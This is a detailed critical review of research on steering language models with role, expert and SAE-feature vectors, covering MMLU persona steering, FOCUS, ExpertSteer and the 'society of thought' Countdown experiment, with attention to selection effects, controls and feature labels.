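Vectors from neighbouring layers are similar and produce similar answers, so 200 settings amount to far fewer than 200 independent attempts. But 20 independent attempts would be enough to match the mathematician vector's score. The usual remedy is to choose the layer and position on one set of questions and report the score on another. Splitting the 287 maths questions in half would leave a standard error of about 0.036 on each half's score, so a convincing test would also need more questions.

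Selection probably does not explain the whole gain, because some of the vectors that raised the maths score had been chosen on other subjects. The vector for an electronics technician, chosen on engineering and computing questions, also raised maths to 0.30, and those for a geneticist and a chemist raised it to 0.29. Of the 26 roles outside maths, 12 raised the maths score at a strength of 3 and five lowered it. The effect may therefore be real, but it is hard to attribute to mathematical expertise when a geneticist vector raises the score almost as much.

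The score may have risen for a reason unrelated to expertise. The test took the model's most likely letter as its answer, so if some letters are correct more often than others, any vector that makes the model favour the most common correct letter will raise the score. Shuffling the options and rerunning the test would show whether this happened.

### Removing a role

If a model relies on its mathematician direction to do maths, removing the direction should harm maths more than other subjects. Potertì and colleagues tested this in Qwen-7B-Chat by ablating the vector they had chosen for each role, at a strength of 1, at every layer and every token.

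| Role removed | Matching subject | Change there | Change in economics | Change in politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | Maths | −4.2% | 0.0% | −1.3% |
| Statistician | Maths | −25.0% | −55.1% | −66.7% |
| Physician | Medicine | −3.2% | 0.0% | −1.3% |
| Dentist | Medicine | −59.7% | −53.1% | −66.7% |
| Financial analyst | Economics | −55.1% | −55.1% | −65.4% |

Removing the mathematician direction changed the maths score by one percentage point. This result can't show much, because the score was already at chance and had little room to fall. Removing the direction for statistician, financial analyst, teacher or any of several other roles lowered the scores in every subject. Without the financial analyst direction, the model scored between 0.20 and 0.28 in the eight subjects, so it was more or less guessing.

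Physicians and dentists share much of their knowledge, yet ablating one role's vector did almost nothing and ablating the other's ruined the model. The difference probably comes from which vector the search selected, not from the occupation. *Embracing Anisotropy* (Roh, Cho and Kim, 2026), a study of unusually large activations, suggests how this could happen. The researchers set one number in every activation of Qwen3-8B to zero, choosing the most damaging one for each subject, and average accuracy on MMLU fell from 73.3% to 22.0%. The same change made little difference for most of the thousands of other numbers. A role vector that happened to line up with one of the critical numbers would seem essential to every subject, whatever role it came from.

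A vector counted as optimal only if adding it raised the score in the matching subject and removing it did not. This criterion explains why none of the 29 ablations improved the matching subject. The ablation scores in other subjects are more informative because they were not part of the criterion, and they show either general damage or very little change.

Most of the helpful directions also did not seem to represent the intended role. The researchers added each of the 6,810 directions that raised a score in the matching subject, at a strength of 3, while asking the model what a diamond symbol represents. Claude 3.5 Haiku then judged whether the reply had anything to do with the role. With a chemist direction, for example, Llama 3.1 8B described the symbol as a small molecule or functional group. Only 1,094 directions (16%) produced a reply related to the role, and the share ranged from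 6% in the smallest Qwen model to 30% in Gemma 2 9B.

Potertì and colleagues point out that this test can miss directions whose meaning the model cannot express in words. But the test was fairly lenient, since the judge accepted repetitive or incoherent replies if they related to the role's field. The low pass rate is further evidence that a vector can raise a score without making the model behave like the expert the vector is named after.

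### Expert vectors without the search

In *FOCUS*, Wang, Zhang and Chu (2026) used a version of Chen and colleagues' persona-vector pipeline to make vectors for experts in finance, law and medicine in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The study is a useful comparison because they worked at layer 20 throughout, as Chen and colleagues had, rather than searching for the best layer.

Adding these vectors to the model usually lowered its accuracy:

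| Test | No steering | Expert prompt | Expert vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional medicine (MMLU) | 77.9 | 75.4 | 68.0 |
| Stock prediction | 50.7 | 48.6 | 44.8 |
| Medical ethics | 73.2 | 72.8 | 71.1 |
| Contract review | 58.2 | 58.0 | 52.5 |
| Legal task "CC" | 27.0 | 27.6 | 34.1 |
| Legal task "PJ" | 66.0 | 56.0 | 48.0 |

The vector raised scores on three of the eight legal tasks, lowered them on four and left one unchanged. The loss of almost ten points in medicine is especially striking because these vectors come from full expert replies and should capture an expert's way of answering better than Potertì and colleagues' vectors do. The comparison includes only one setting for plain steering, so a smaller steering strength might have done less harm.

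Wang, Zhang and Chu attribute the losses to overlap between the vectors. A financial expert may need to take risks that a medical expert should avoid, and a vector that mixes general expertise with one field's habits could apply those habits in a field where they are wrong. They therefore made a fourth vector, q, for experts in general. They ablated the direction of q from each of the other three vectors, instead of from the model's activations, and rescaled all four to length one.

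Suppose the general vector is q = (1, 0, 0), the medical vector is (3, 4, 0) and the legal vector is (3, 2, 2). Removing the general part from the medical and legal vectors leaves (0, 4, 0) and (0, 2, 2), which lowers their cosine similarity from 0.82 to 0.71. Both are now perpendicular to q but still overlap with each other, so this step alone can't separate medical from legal behaviour.

The separation also depends on a gate, a small network that reads the output of the layer's feed-forward step and gives each of the four vectors a weight. The weights are never negative and always add up to one. The model then adds a mixture of the vectors to the residual stream:

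h' = h + 2 × (w₁q + w₂f + w₃l + w₄m)

Here f, l and m are the new vectors for finance, law and medicine. The gate should put most of the weight on m for a purely medical question, and divide it between l and m for a question of medical law. Because the weights add up to one, the gate can change the mixture but can't turn all the vectors off.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to answer questions from a single field, with a penalty when the gate favours the wrong expert. In the second, training also includes questions that combine fields, and the penalty is removed.

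### What fine-tuning contributes to FOCUS

The complete method scored higher than the original model on every test. The score rose from 27.0 to 86.4 on the CC task, from 58.2 to 83.2 on contract review and from 77.9 to 79.0 on professional medicine. But the model also learned from thousands of questions, so these gains don't come from steering alone. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the CC score to 78.0 and the contract score to 81.1, which suggests that training accounts for most of the improvement on both.

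When Wang, Zhang and Chu set the multiplier in the formula to 0 instead of 2, which left the vectors out, the score on professional medicine was 77.8, almost the same as the original model's. So in medicine the training did not help by itself, and adding the vectors raised the score by about 1.2 points, or only about three more correct answers on the 272-question test. Multipliers of 5 and 10 lowered the score to 72.0 and 71.0.

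The second experiment kept the training and the gate but used the original, overlapping vectors. Scores were lower on all twelve tests, by 0.9 to 1.8 points. The differences are small, but their consistency is reasonable evidence that removing the general part helps within this system. It doesn't show that the new vectors would help a model that hasn't been fine-tuned, because the researchers did not report adding them to one.

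### Borrowing a direction from another model

Every vector so far comes from the model it steers. In *EXPERTSTEER*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead take vectors from a second, specialised model, such as a version of Llama trained on medical text. They train a classifier to tell the specialist's activations on medical text from its activations on other text, and use the direction that most affects the classifier's output. If the two models' activations differ in size, a small network converts the vector to fit the steered model. The researchers then add the vector at layers where the two models' activations are least similar.

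The layers and steering strength were chosen on a separate development set, so selection on the test questions did not inflate the results. Average accuracy on three medical tests rose from 52.0% to 57.0% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 49.7% to 54.0% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On three financial tests, Qwen improved from 65.5% to 70.9%. Gemma 2 2B gained only about one point in medicine. These are the best results for expert steering without fine-tuning, and on the medical tests the steered Llama did slightly better than a version fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

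The results depended heavily on how the researchers extracted the direction. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, unsteered Llama scored 45.6%. Steering with the classifier's direction raised this to 53.6%, but a difference-in-means vector from the same specialist lowered it to 42.6%. This might help explain why FOCUS's plain vectors, which were also differences in means, did so badly.

It is less clear what passes from one model to the other. At each layer, the method adds the same vector whatever the question, so the vector can't contain the answers to particular medical questions. It may help the model to use knowledge it already has. On a test of financial sentiment, Qwen scored 76.2% without steering and 78.4% with it, although the specialist scored only 64.3%. Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to extra knowledge that the steering uncovers, but a better match to the test's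 format would also explain it.

The conversion between models is also open to doubt, because the converting network learns only to compress the specialist's activations and rebuild them. Nothing in its training requires the compressed version to use the same directions as the target model, so a converted medical direction could point almost anywhere. Yet steering Qwen with a converted vector from a Llama specialist worked nearly as well in medicine as steering Llama directly. Vectors from general-purpose models helped less than those from specialists, which suggests that the source matters. Adding random vectors, with the layers and strength tuned in the same way, would test this more strongly.

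### Low scores that may not reflect ability

Several of the maths results start from scores near chance, even in models that are good at maths. In Wang, Wu and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 25.5% on the MMLU maths questions but 86.8% on GSM8K, where it could write out its working. The maths specialist model they took the vector from scored 25.1% and 91.6%. The low MMLU scores evidently reflect something about the test format more than an inability to do maths. ExpertSteer raised Llama's MMLU maths score to 32.0% but its GSM8K score only to 88.4%.

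A similar gap appears when models do write out their reasoning. In *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering* (2025), Wang, Shu and colleagues gave models a prompt describing a maths teacher or a quiz contestant and found which SAE features became more active. They combined the top 15, which had labels such as "math" and "quiz", into a steering vector. Steering without the role prompt beat the unsteered model in 25 of 27 comparisons and matched it in the other two, whereas the role prompt alone helped in only 12.

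The largest gains came when the prompt contained no worked examples. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, steering raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 31.9% to 39.8%. With four worked examples, the unsteered model scored 72.2%, and steering added only 0.4 percentage points.

Examples can improve reasoning, but they also show the model how to give its answer. The models had at most 150 tokens to reason and reply, and without examples they often did not use a consistent format. GPT-4o then had to extract the answer from the text. Gemma 2 2B scored 63.1% on CommonsenseQA with four examples but only 17.2% with none, below the 20% expected from guessing. Many of its replies without examples probably contained no usable answer, so a vector could raise the score just by making the model more likely to state one.

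Steering changed the model's working in at least one case. The problem was to find how many packs of DVDs someone could buy with $93 if each cost $107 before a $106 discount. Without steering, the model ignored the discount and divided 93 by 107. With steering, it worked out that a pack cost $1, then gave the correct answer, 93. Researchers could find out how common such cases are by counting the replies without an answer before and after steering, then comparing accuracy on the questions the model answered both times.

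## Steering a reasoning model towards conversation

Role-play features may have raised scores partly by getting models to state an answer in a usable form. A better test of whether steering improves reasoning would use a model that reasons at length in writing and a problem that it can solve only by searching. In a test of this kind, reported in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) doubled a small model's accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle by adding one SAE feature associated with surprise in conversation. They see this as evidence that models reason better when their reasoning resembles a discussion.

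### The society-of-thought thesis

Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long reasoning trace before they answer. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt many problems and strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A common explanation for the models' success is that longer traces let them do more computation.

Kim and colleagues argue that length alone is not enough. They propose that the models implicitly simulate an exchange between several perspectives that differ in personality and expertise and challenge one another, which they call a "society of thought". The idea draws on research into human groups and on Mercier and Sperber's theory that human reasoning evolved primarily as a social process.

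To look for such exchanges, Kim and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, count four conversational behaviours in each trace:

- **Question-answering:** posing a question and later answering it, as in "Why...? Because..."
- **Perspective shift:** moving to a different idea, assumption or approach
- **Conflict of perspectives:** disagreeing with or correcting something earlier, as in "Wait, that can't be right"
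- **Reconciliation:** combining conflicting views, as in "So perhaps both are true if..."

The judge's counts agreed reasonably well with a human rater's, with scores from 0.63 for question-answering to 0.86 for conflict, where 1 is perfect agreement. But none of these behaviours requires more than one voice. Someone doing a crossword alone might ask what a clue means, try another reading and notice a mistake. The counts measure how much a trace resembles a conversation, which it can do without the model simulating several speakers.

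The researchers compared two reasoning models with their most closely related ordinary chat models on 8,262 problems in logic, maths, science and other subjects. The table gives the difference in the percentage of traces that contained a behaviour more than once, adjusted for the problem and trace length.

| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 vs DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B vs Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | +34.5 | +45.9 |
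| Perspective shift | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | +1.2 (not significant) | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | +19.1 | +34.4 |

Most of the differences are large. However, DeepSeek-R1 did not show conflict significantly more often than DeepSeek-V3 in traces of similar length, and conflict is central to the thesis.

Kim and colleagues also estimated how much of the reasoning models' advantage in accuracy came through social behaviours, which include the four above and roles such as agreeing and asking for opinions. They put the share at more than 20% in the paper, but at over 60% in an abstract posted on Google's research site. In the analysis behind the lower figure, each extra perspective shift or conflict was associated with accuracy about 0.6 percentage points lower, other things being equal. A model may correct itself more often when it is already struggling, so this doesn't show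 that conflict is harmful. The steering experiment matters because correlations like these can't settle whether conversation helps.

### Choosing the feature

The researchers steered DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B rather than the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek made the smaller model by training a Llama model on R1's output. The researchers used an existing SAE for the residual stream at layer 15, with a dictionary of 32,768 features.

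The SAE learned its features from SlimPajama, a large collection of general text. Its configuration name on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing SAE features, indicates that the training included no text from OpenR1-Math, a dataset of mathematical reasoning. A label that fits a feature in ordinary writing may therefore fit less well in a reasoning trace.

Kim and colleagues narrowed down the dictionary in four steps:

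1. For each feature, they collected about 50 passages in which it was strongly active.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheaper Google model, judged whether each passage was a conversation or one person's thoughts. The share of conversations is the feature's "conversation ratio".
3. They kept features with a ratio above 50% that were active mostly within the first four tokens of a sentence.
4. From these, they chose feature 30939.

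Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised feature 30939 as "a discourse marker for surprise, realization, or acknowledgment". It activates on words like "Oh!" when people are taking turns to speak. Its conversation ratio was 65.7%, in the 99th percentile. It was active on only 0.016% of tokens, or about one in 6,000. The researchers chose it because studies of human conversation suggest that expressions of surprise signal a shift between contrasting perspectives.

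The label also allows a less social interpretation. People say "oh" when they notice a mistake, and noticing mistakes helps with arithmetic even for someone working alone. About a third of the passages were not conversations.

### The Countdown puzzle

In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, using addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and brackets. It can use each number only once. The experiment's prompt gave an example with the numbers 79, 17 and 60, where the target was 36 and one solution is 79 + 17 − 60.

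A harder example from the paper has the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32. A solver might begin with 30 + 4 = 34, find no way to get from 34 to 32 with 25 and 3, and give up on that approach. Working backwards from the target is more productive. Since 32 = 8 × 4, it would be enough to make 8 from 25, 30 and 3. That is possible, because 30 − 25 = 5 and 5 + 3 = 8. The solution is:

(30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32

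This search includes all four "cognitive behaviours" that Kim and colleagues counted alongside the conversational ones. Giving up on 34 is backtracking, starting from 32 is backward chaining, deciding to make 8 is subgoal setting, and checking that the result equals 32 is verification.

Countdown puzzles are hard to solve at a glance, but their solutions are easy to check. Four numbers can go in 24 orders, with 64 choices of three operations and five ways to place the brackets. That makes 7,680 expressions, although many are equivalent. A model that keeps trying therefore has a good chance of eventually finding a solution, and it can recognise one.

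### Accuracy at each strength

The researchers steered with the feature's decoder vector at every token the model generated. They tried seven strengths, from −15 to 15 in steps of 5, with 1,024 problems at each. Accuracy was lower at −15 and 15, which they attributed to excessive steering, and they excluded those two strengths from the rest of the analysis. The numbers of problems solved below are calculated from the percentages.

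| Steering strength | Accuracy | Problems solved (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 23.8% | 244 |
| 0 | 27.1% | 278 |
| +10 | 54.8% | 561 |

The gain at +10 is 27.7 percentage points, with a standard error of about two points, which is too large to be explained by chance or by choosing the best of a few steering strengths. The loss at −10 is much less certain. It is 3.3 points, or about 1.7 standard errors if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. As with the mathematician vector, counting the individual answers that changed would be a better test.

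Given the work on steering strength by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, one would expect accuracy to rise and then fall. Still, the traces at +15 could help test the idea that more conversation means better reasoning. Their lower accuracy would count against it if they were coherent and even more conversational than those at +10, but not if they were mostly repetition.

### Changes in the reasoning traces

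Gemini 2.5 Pro counted the conversational and cognitive behaviours in the steered and unsteered traces. These are the average changes per trace:

| Behaviour | From 0 to +10 | From 0 to −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | +2.20 | −0.83 |
| Perspective shift | +1.16 | −0.97 |
| Conflict of perspectives | +1.06 | −1.35 |
| Reconciliation | +0.42 | −0.05 |
| Verification | +5.82 | −2.30 |
| Backtracking | +0.88 | −1.14 |
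| Subgoal setting | +0.62 | −0.17 |
| Backward chaining | +0.81 | −0.35 |

The figures for the four conversational behaviours are adjusted for trace length, but those for the four cognitive behaviours are simple differences. A longer trace has room for more checks, so some of the increase in verification may be due to length. The judge's counts matched a human rater's almost perfectly for verification (0.98), but less well for subgoal setting (0.56) and backward chaining (0.58).

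Steering clearly made the traces more conversational. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) had already shown similar control over two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On 50 reasoning tasks, adding the steering vectors made the models backtrack, express uncertainty and test examples more, and subtracting the vectors made them do so less. This supports one part of Kim and colleagues' result, that steering can change a model's written reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the change makes answers more accurate.

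Steering to +10 raised accuracy by 27.7 points, while steering to −10 lowered it by only 3.3, even though steering to −10 removed more conflict and backtracking than steering to +10 added. If conflict and backtracking were responsible for most of the gain, we would expect a larger loss at −10. Verification and question-answering fit the accuracy results better, because they rose much more at +10 than they fell at −10.

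But the problems the model solves without steering may be the easy ones, where its first or second idea works and it rarely needs to backtrack. Suppressing backtracking would then do little harm, even if harder problems required it. Comparing the difficulty of the problems gained at +10 and those lost at −10 could test this.

### Longer traces and extra attempts

The paper gives traces at three steering strengths for a problem with the numbers 46, 54, 52 and 77 and a target of 75. Without steering, the model wrote a few lines, introduced 2.5, 1.5 and 3, which were not among the given numbers, and gave an equation that equals 127.6. At a strength of −10, it miscopied 52 as 54 and gave an equation that it said equalled 75 but actually equals 100.

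At +10, the trace is many times longer. The model tried one combination after another, often starting with "Wait" or "Another idea", before finding a solution:

(46 + 54) + (52 − 77) = 75

It then checked the arithmetic and confirmed that it had used each number once. By any ordinary standard, this is better reasoning than in the other two traces. But the model also searched far more, and the accuracy comparison does not adjust for that.

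A rough calculation shows how much extra searching could matter. Suppose that the unsteered model could make k separate attempts at each problem, each with a 27.1% chance of success, and keep any solution it found. Its accuracy would be:

1 − (1 − 0.271)ᵏ

This gives 46.9% for two attempts and 61.3% for three. The true figures would be lower because real attempts are not independent, and a model that fails a problem once is likely to fail it again. Even so, a few ordinary attempts might match the steered model's 54.8%.

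This matters because Kim and colleagues argue that conversation contributes something beyond extra computation. One could test that by letting the unsteered model start again on each problem until it had written as many tokens as the steered model. Adjusting for length in a regression, as the researchers did for the conversational behaviours, would be less convincing, because if most steered traces are long and most unsteered ones are short, there are few of similar length to compare.

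Another possibility is that steering pushes the small model, which learned from R1's output, into R1's long, exploratory style from the first few words, and that most of the other changes follow from that. The unsteered trace begins "To achieve the target number", while the steered one begins "Okay, so I have this problem". Goodfire's *under the hood of a reasoning model*, an account of experiments by an interpretability company, quotes a similar opening from the full-size R1: "Okay, so the user has asked a question about..."

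Two example traces are not enough to establish this, but researchers could easily test it by starting the unsteered model's trace with the words "Okay, so I have this problem" and letting it continue. If its accuracy rose to around 55%, the feature would matter mainly because it starts a long trace. If accuracy stayed near 27%, the continued steering would have some further effect.

### How the answers were scored

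Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite marked a solution as correct if its final value matched the target. As described, this criterion omits the rule about which numbers a solution may use. In the puzzle with 25, 30, 3 and 4, the answer 30 + 2 has the right value, but 2 is not one of the given numbers. The unsteered model invented numbers in the example above, so lenient marking might raise its score more than the steered model's, which would make the reported gain too small. A short program could check every equation exactly.

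*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses a stricter criterion for Countdown. Its model earned a point only for finding a correct equation with the given numbers. The paper also limits each response to about 1,000 tokens, in training and on its 1,024 test problems.

A limit like that would matter a lot for a model that writes very long traces. Kim and colleagues mention neither a token limit nor a rule for unfinished answers when they describe their scoring. They seem unlikely to have left out unfinished traces, since one of their later analyses includes 2,048 traces, exactly two for each problem. Leaving them out could have inflated the steered score, because the traces that reach an answer probably come from easier problems. If they counted unfinished traces as wrong, this would have lowered the steered score most, because steered traces are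 long, and the true benefit of steering could be larger than 27.7 points.

### Random features as controls

The researchers checked whether adding almost any feature would disturb the model enough to make it search for longer. They steered with 300 conversational features and 300 non-conversational ones, all chosen at random, and tested each on 16 random problems, for 4,800 attempts per group.

Accuracy was 4.17 percentage points higher with the conversational features than with the non-conversational ones (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.8). This gives some support to the idea that conversational features help in general, though the effect is small. Feature 30939 produced a much larger gain than either group, so most of its benefit seems to come from something that a typical conversational feature lacks.

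Even the 4.17 points may not be due to conversation. A feature counted as conversational if its conversation ratio was above the average for all features and it was active mainly near the start of a sentence. Non-conversational features only needed a below-average ratio, so the two groups differ in where their features are active as well as in subject matter. A feature that is active at the start of sentences might lead the model to begin new lines of thought even if the feature has nothing to do with conversation. Features active at the start of sentences in recipes or instruction manuals would make a better comparison.

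Kim and colleagues also set the steering strength differently in the two experiments. In the main experiment, they tried seven fixed strengths and reported results for a strength of 10. In the comparison with random features, they set each feature's strength to twice the highest activation they had seen for it in ordinary text. They do not say what strength this gives for feature 30939, so its result in that comparison may come from a different strength than the 54.8% did.

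Such a rule makes sense because features naturally differ in how strongly they activate, but it tests each control at only one strength. Feature 30939 itself did worse at 15 than at 10, and some of the random features may have scored badly because the rule set their strength too high. It would be fairer to try several strengths for each control and choose the best one on separate problems.

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) uses a simpler control, random vectors of matching length, as Kocielnik and colleagues did for risk-taking. If k of N random directions do at least as well as the steering vector, the p-value is:

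p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

That study uses at most 20 random directions, so p can't fall below 1/21, or about 0.048. With 300 random directions, the minimum would be 1/301, or about 0.003, which would allow a much stricter test of whether feature 30939 is special.

However, 16 problems are too few to judge an individual control. At an accuracy of 27.1%, the standard error on 16 problems is about 11 percentage points. Among 300 features with no effect, about four would get at least nine problems right by luck, an accuracy of 56% or more. Rerunning the best-scoring controls on all 1,024 problems would show whether any match feature 30939. If several non-conversational ones did, the case for conversation would be much weaker.

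### Direct and indirect effects

Kim and colleagues next asked how steering raised accuracy. They fitted a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions, to the traces at strengths 0 and +10. It estimates how much steering increased each of the four cognitive behaviours, and how strongly each behaviour was associated with a correct answer. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect through that behaviour. Whatever remains is the direct effect:

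| Path | Estimated effect on accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.228 | 0.183 to 0.273 |
| Through the cognitive behaviours | 0.066 | 0.046 to 0.086 |

The two add up to 0.294, so the measured strategies account for 0.066 / 0.294, or about 22%, of the modelled effect. That is about 29 more correct answers per 100 problems, of which an estimated six to seven come through verification, subgoal setting and backward chaining. The path through backtracking was not significant, which is consistent with the weak link between backtracking and accuracy at −10.

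The researchers interpret the direct effect as a sign that conversational features help the model explore possible solutions more effectively. That could be right, but "direct" only means that the counts of the four strategies don't explain the effect. The 0.228 could include the effects of a longer search, a different opening or fewer invented numbers. It could also include better verification, because the counts don't measure how carefully the model checked its work.

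More surprisingly, this model does not include the four conversational behaviours, so it does not estimate how much of the gain came through questions, conflicts or reconciliation, which is what the thesis is about. Even the 22% is a causal estimate only under strong assumptions about what else affects both the strategies and accuracy.

### How far the result extends

The large gain comes from one hand-picked feature in one small model on one kind of puzzle. Countdown is unusually well suited to a model that keeps trying, because each new idea is quick to test and a correct answer is obvious. On a medical or historical question, a model could raise objections and consider alternatives for pages with no such way to tell which is right. Testing the same feature at the same strength on such questions would show whether the benefit depends on answers being easy to check.

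It is also unclear whether the method would work on a larger model. Goodfire reports that steering the full-size R1 fails unless it begins after the usual opening words of the model's reasoning. Kim and colleagues steered their 8-billion-parameter model at every token from the start, so repeating the experiment on R1 would probably require a change to the procedure.

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* appeared at ICML in 2026, but there does not seem to be a published replication of its steering result. The paper's training experiments are probably better evidence that a conversational format helps. In those experiments, models that had first learned from dialogues improved faster than models that had first learned from monologues. The steering intervention changed style, length and accuracy together, so the conversation and the correct answers could be separate effects of the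 same internal change.

Even if conversation does help, what happens inside the model could be explained in different ways. The model might represent several characters with different roles and switch between them. Or it might have learned, without representing any speakers, that certain phrases are useful, for example because a correction usually follows "wait". Kim and colleagues take no position on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion.

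The newsletter Import AI (2026) went much further, citing the paper as support for the view that "LLMs are becoming alive", in the sense that they must simulate the world and other minds to solve hard problems. The Countdown experiment gives this view little support, because a model that had learned only to write "wait" and check its arithmetic could show the same increase in accuracy.

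## Which personality and expertise features changed

Kim and colleagues argue that the voices in a trace differ in personality and expertise, though they leave open whether it contains several speakers. As evidence, they compared the number of active SAE features in steered and unsteered traces. Steering towards surprise clearly increased the number of active features they had classed as related to personality or expertise, but many of these features seem to have little to do with either. They also used a model judge to look for distinct voices in the text of larger models' traces.

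### Sorting the dictionary by label

Kim and colleagues used the same dictionary of 32,768 features as in the steering experiment. They sorted it as follows:

1. They took a short label for each feature from Neuronpedia. GPT-4o-mini had written the labels after seeing the passages where each feature was most active.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored each label from 0 to 100 for its relevance to personality traits.
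3. With a separate prompt, the same model scored each label from 0 to 100 for its relevance to domain expertise.
4. The researchers used a cut-off of 50 to decide whether a feature belonged to either category. The remaining features were "other".

This gave 5,455 personality features (17% of the dictionary) and 15,436 expertise features (47%). Together they make up about 64% of the dictionary if no feature is in both groups.

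A category that includes almost half of the features in a general-purpose dictionary must be very broad. The scoring prompt's definition of expertise includes "specialized terminology and concepts", so a label that mentions any technical subject can qualify. The personality prompt lists risk-taking as a trait, which may be why a feature for "gambling or casino contexts" scored 75.

Gemini scored only the labels, so its scores could not show whether a label was wrong. Even a label that fits its examples well can fail on new text. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight features that never activated on passages written to match their labels, though those labels had scored above 0.9 for accuracy. For three of the eight, the cause may have been the way the passages began.

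A label based on what activates a feature can also fail to describe how the feature affects the output. On Neuronpedia, feature 81 in this dictionary is labeled "named entities, such as people and places", yet the words it promotes most include "again" and its Portuguese equivalent, "novamente". Another label, "details related to various aspects of analyses, frameworks, or processes", is too vague to show whether the feature relates to expertise.

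### Coverage and entropy

For each trace, the researchers passed the layer 15 activations through the SAE's encoder and recorded which features were active at each token. They then calculated two measures of diversity for each category.

Coverage is the number of different features in the category that are active at least once in the trace. Entropy measures how evenly the activity is spread among them. If pᵢ is feature i's share of all the activity in the category, then:

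H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is zero when only one feature is active and highest when all the features are equally common. The table gives both measures for invented traces and a category with four features, A to D. The numbers under each letter are the tokens on which that feature is active.

| Trace | A | B | C | D | Coverage | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 |
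| Twice as long, same mixture | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 |
| One dominant feature | 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.59 |
| More even | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.17 |

The last two traces have the same coverage, but the even one has about twice the entropy. Repeating the same mixture changes neither measure.

The paper's printed formula uses raw token counts instead of shares. It would give −18 for the short trace and −50 for the one twice as long. Steered traces are much longer, so their entropy would be far lower than in unsteered ones, but Kim and colleagues report a small increase. They probably calculated entropy from shares and misprinted the formula.

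### The increase at a strength of +10

The researchers compared traces for the same 1,024 Countdown problems, adjusting for the problem and for the logarithm of trace length. The differences between the steered and unsteered traces were:

| Category | Extra features active per trace | 95% confidence interval | Share of the category | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 316 | 277 to 355 | 5.8% | +0.262 |
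| Expertise | 391 | 314 to 469 | 2.5% | +0.096 |

The entropy figures are easier to interpret as an effective number of features, e^H, which is the number of equally common features that would have the same entropy. If the researchers used natural logarithms, as in the toy example, the effective number rose by about 30% for personality and 10% for expertise.

The expertise category is almost three times as large as the personality category, but it gained only a quarter more features than the personality category did. Steering therefore had a proportionally larger effect on personality features, which fits Kim and colleagues' account better than a uniform increase across the dictionary would. The result also fits a simpler explanation, because the steered traces are full of phrases like "Hmm" and "Okay, so", and features that respond to informal or emotional language are likely to have labels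 that score highly for personality.

### What the listed features respond to

Kim and colleagues list 16 features from each category that were active more often after steering. These are some examples, with each label's score for its category and the feature's activation ratio before and after steering:

| Feature | Label | Category | Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21065 | Informal expressions of confusion or frustration regarding societal issues | Personality | 75 | 0.027 | 0.134 |
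| 26139 | Phrases related to social interaction and community engagement | Personality | 70 | 0.059 | 0.143 |
| 26139 | Mathematical concepts related to integers and their properties | Expertise | 85 | 0.059 | 0.143 |
| 10105 | Numeric values and their mathematical operations | Expertise | 60 | 0.218 | 0.386 |
| 11452 | Alternative medical treatments (shortened) | Expertise | 95 | 0.299 | 0.351 |
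| 24623 | Automotive engineering and intelligent systems (shortened) | Expertise | 95 | 0.269 | 0.320 |

Features 26139 and 14476 appear in both lists, with the same activation ratios but different labels. The label for feature 14476 is about "emotional or sensational themes" in one list and about quantities and units in the other. At least two features therefore seem to have counted towards both categories, so the true total may be below 64% of the dictionary.

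The double labels also weaken the paper's own examples. Its main text names features 26139, 14476 and 21065 as personality features that steering made more active. In an arithmetic puzzle, the first two are far more likely to be responding to integers and quantities than to community engagement or sensational stories. The label for 21065 describes confusion and frustration, which suit a trace that repeatedly reaches dead ends, but the full label includes "regarding societal issues", which Countdown does not involve.

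Thirteen of the 16 expertise features have labels about numbers or mathematics, and another concerns "transitions and conclusions in a logical argument". Unsurprisingly, a model activates these features more often when it tries more sums. The increase also doesn't suggest a discussion among different experts, because all thirteen belong to the same field. Several have nearly identical labels, such as "equations or mathematical expressions" and "mathematical expressions and their transformations".

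Coverage counts each of these as a separate feature, so it can rise without any new field of expertise. Such overlap is common in SAE dictionaries. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) found only 235 different labels among 722 features labelled by human experts, and 101 of those features shared the label "plural nouns". Grouping features with similar meanings before counting them would give a better estimate of how many subjects a trace covers.

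Only two of the listed features, labelled as alternative medicine and automotive engineering, seem to come from other fields, and they have the highest expertise scores of the 16. However, the traces are about combining four numbers, so these features are very unlikely to be responding to the subjects in their labels. The alternative medicine feature already had an activation ratio of 0.299 in these traces before steering. Kim and colleagues also give "financial concepts" as an example of an expertise label, but a feature with that label might respond to any number that could be a price. Showing that it reflected expertise would require evidence that the model used financial knowledge.

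Neuronpedia also hosts an SAE trained on mathematical reasoning for the same model and layer, which may provide better labels for this purpose. Repeating the analysis with it would show whether the personality features still appear when the labels come from text more like a Countdown trace.

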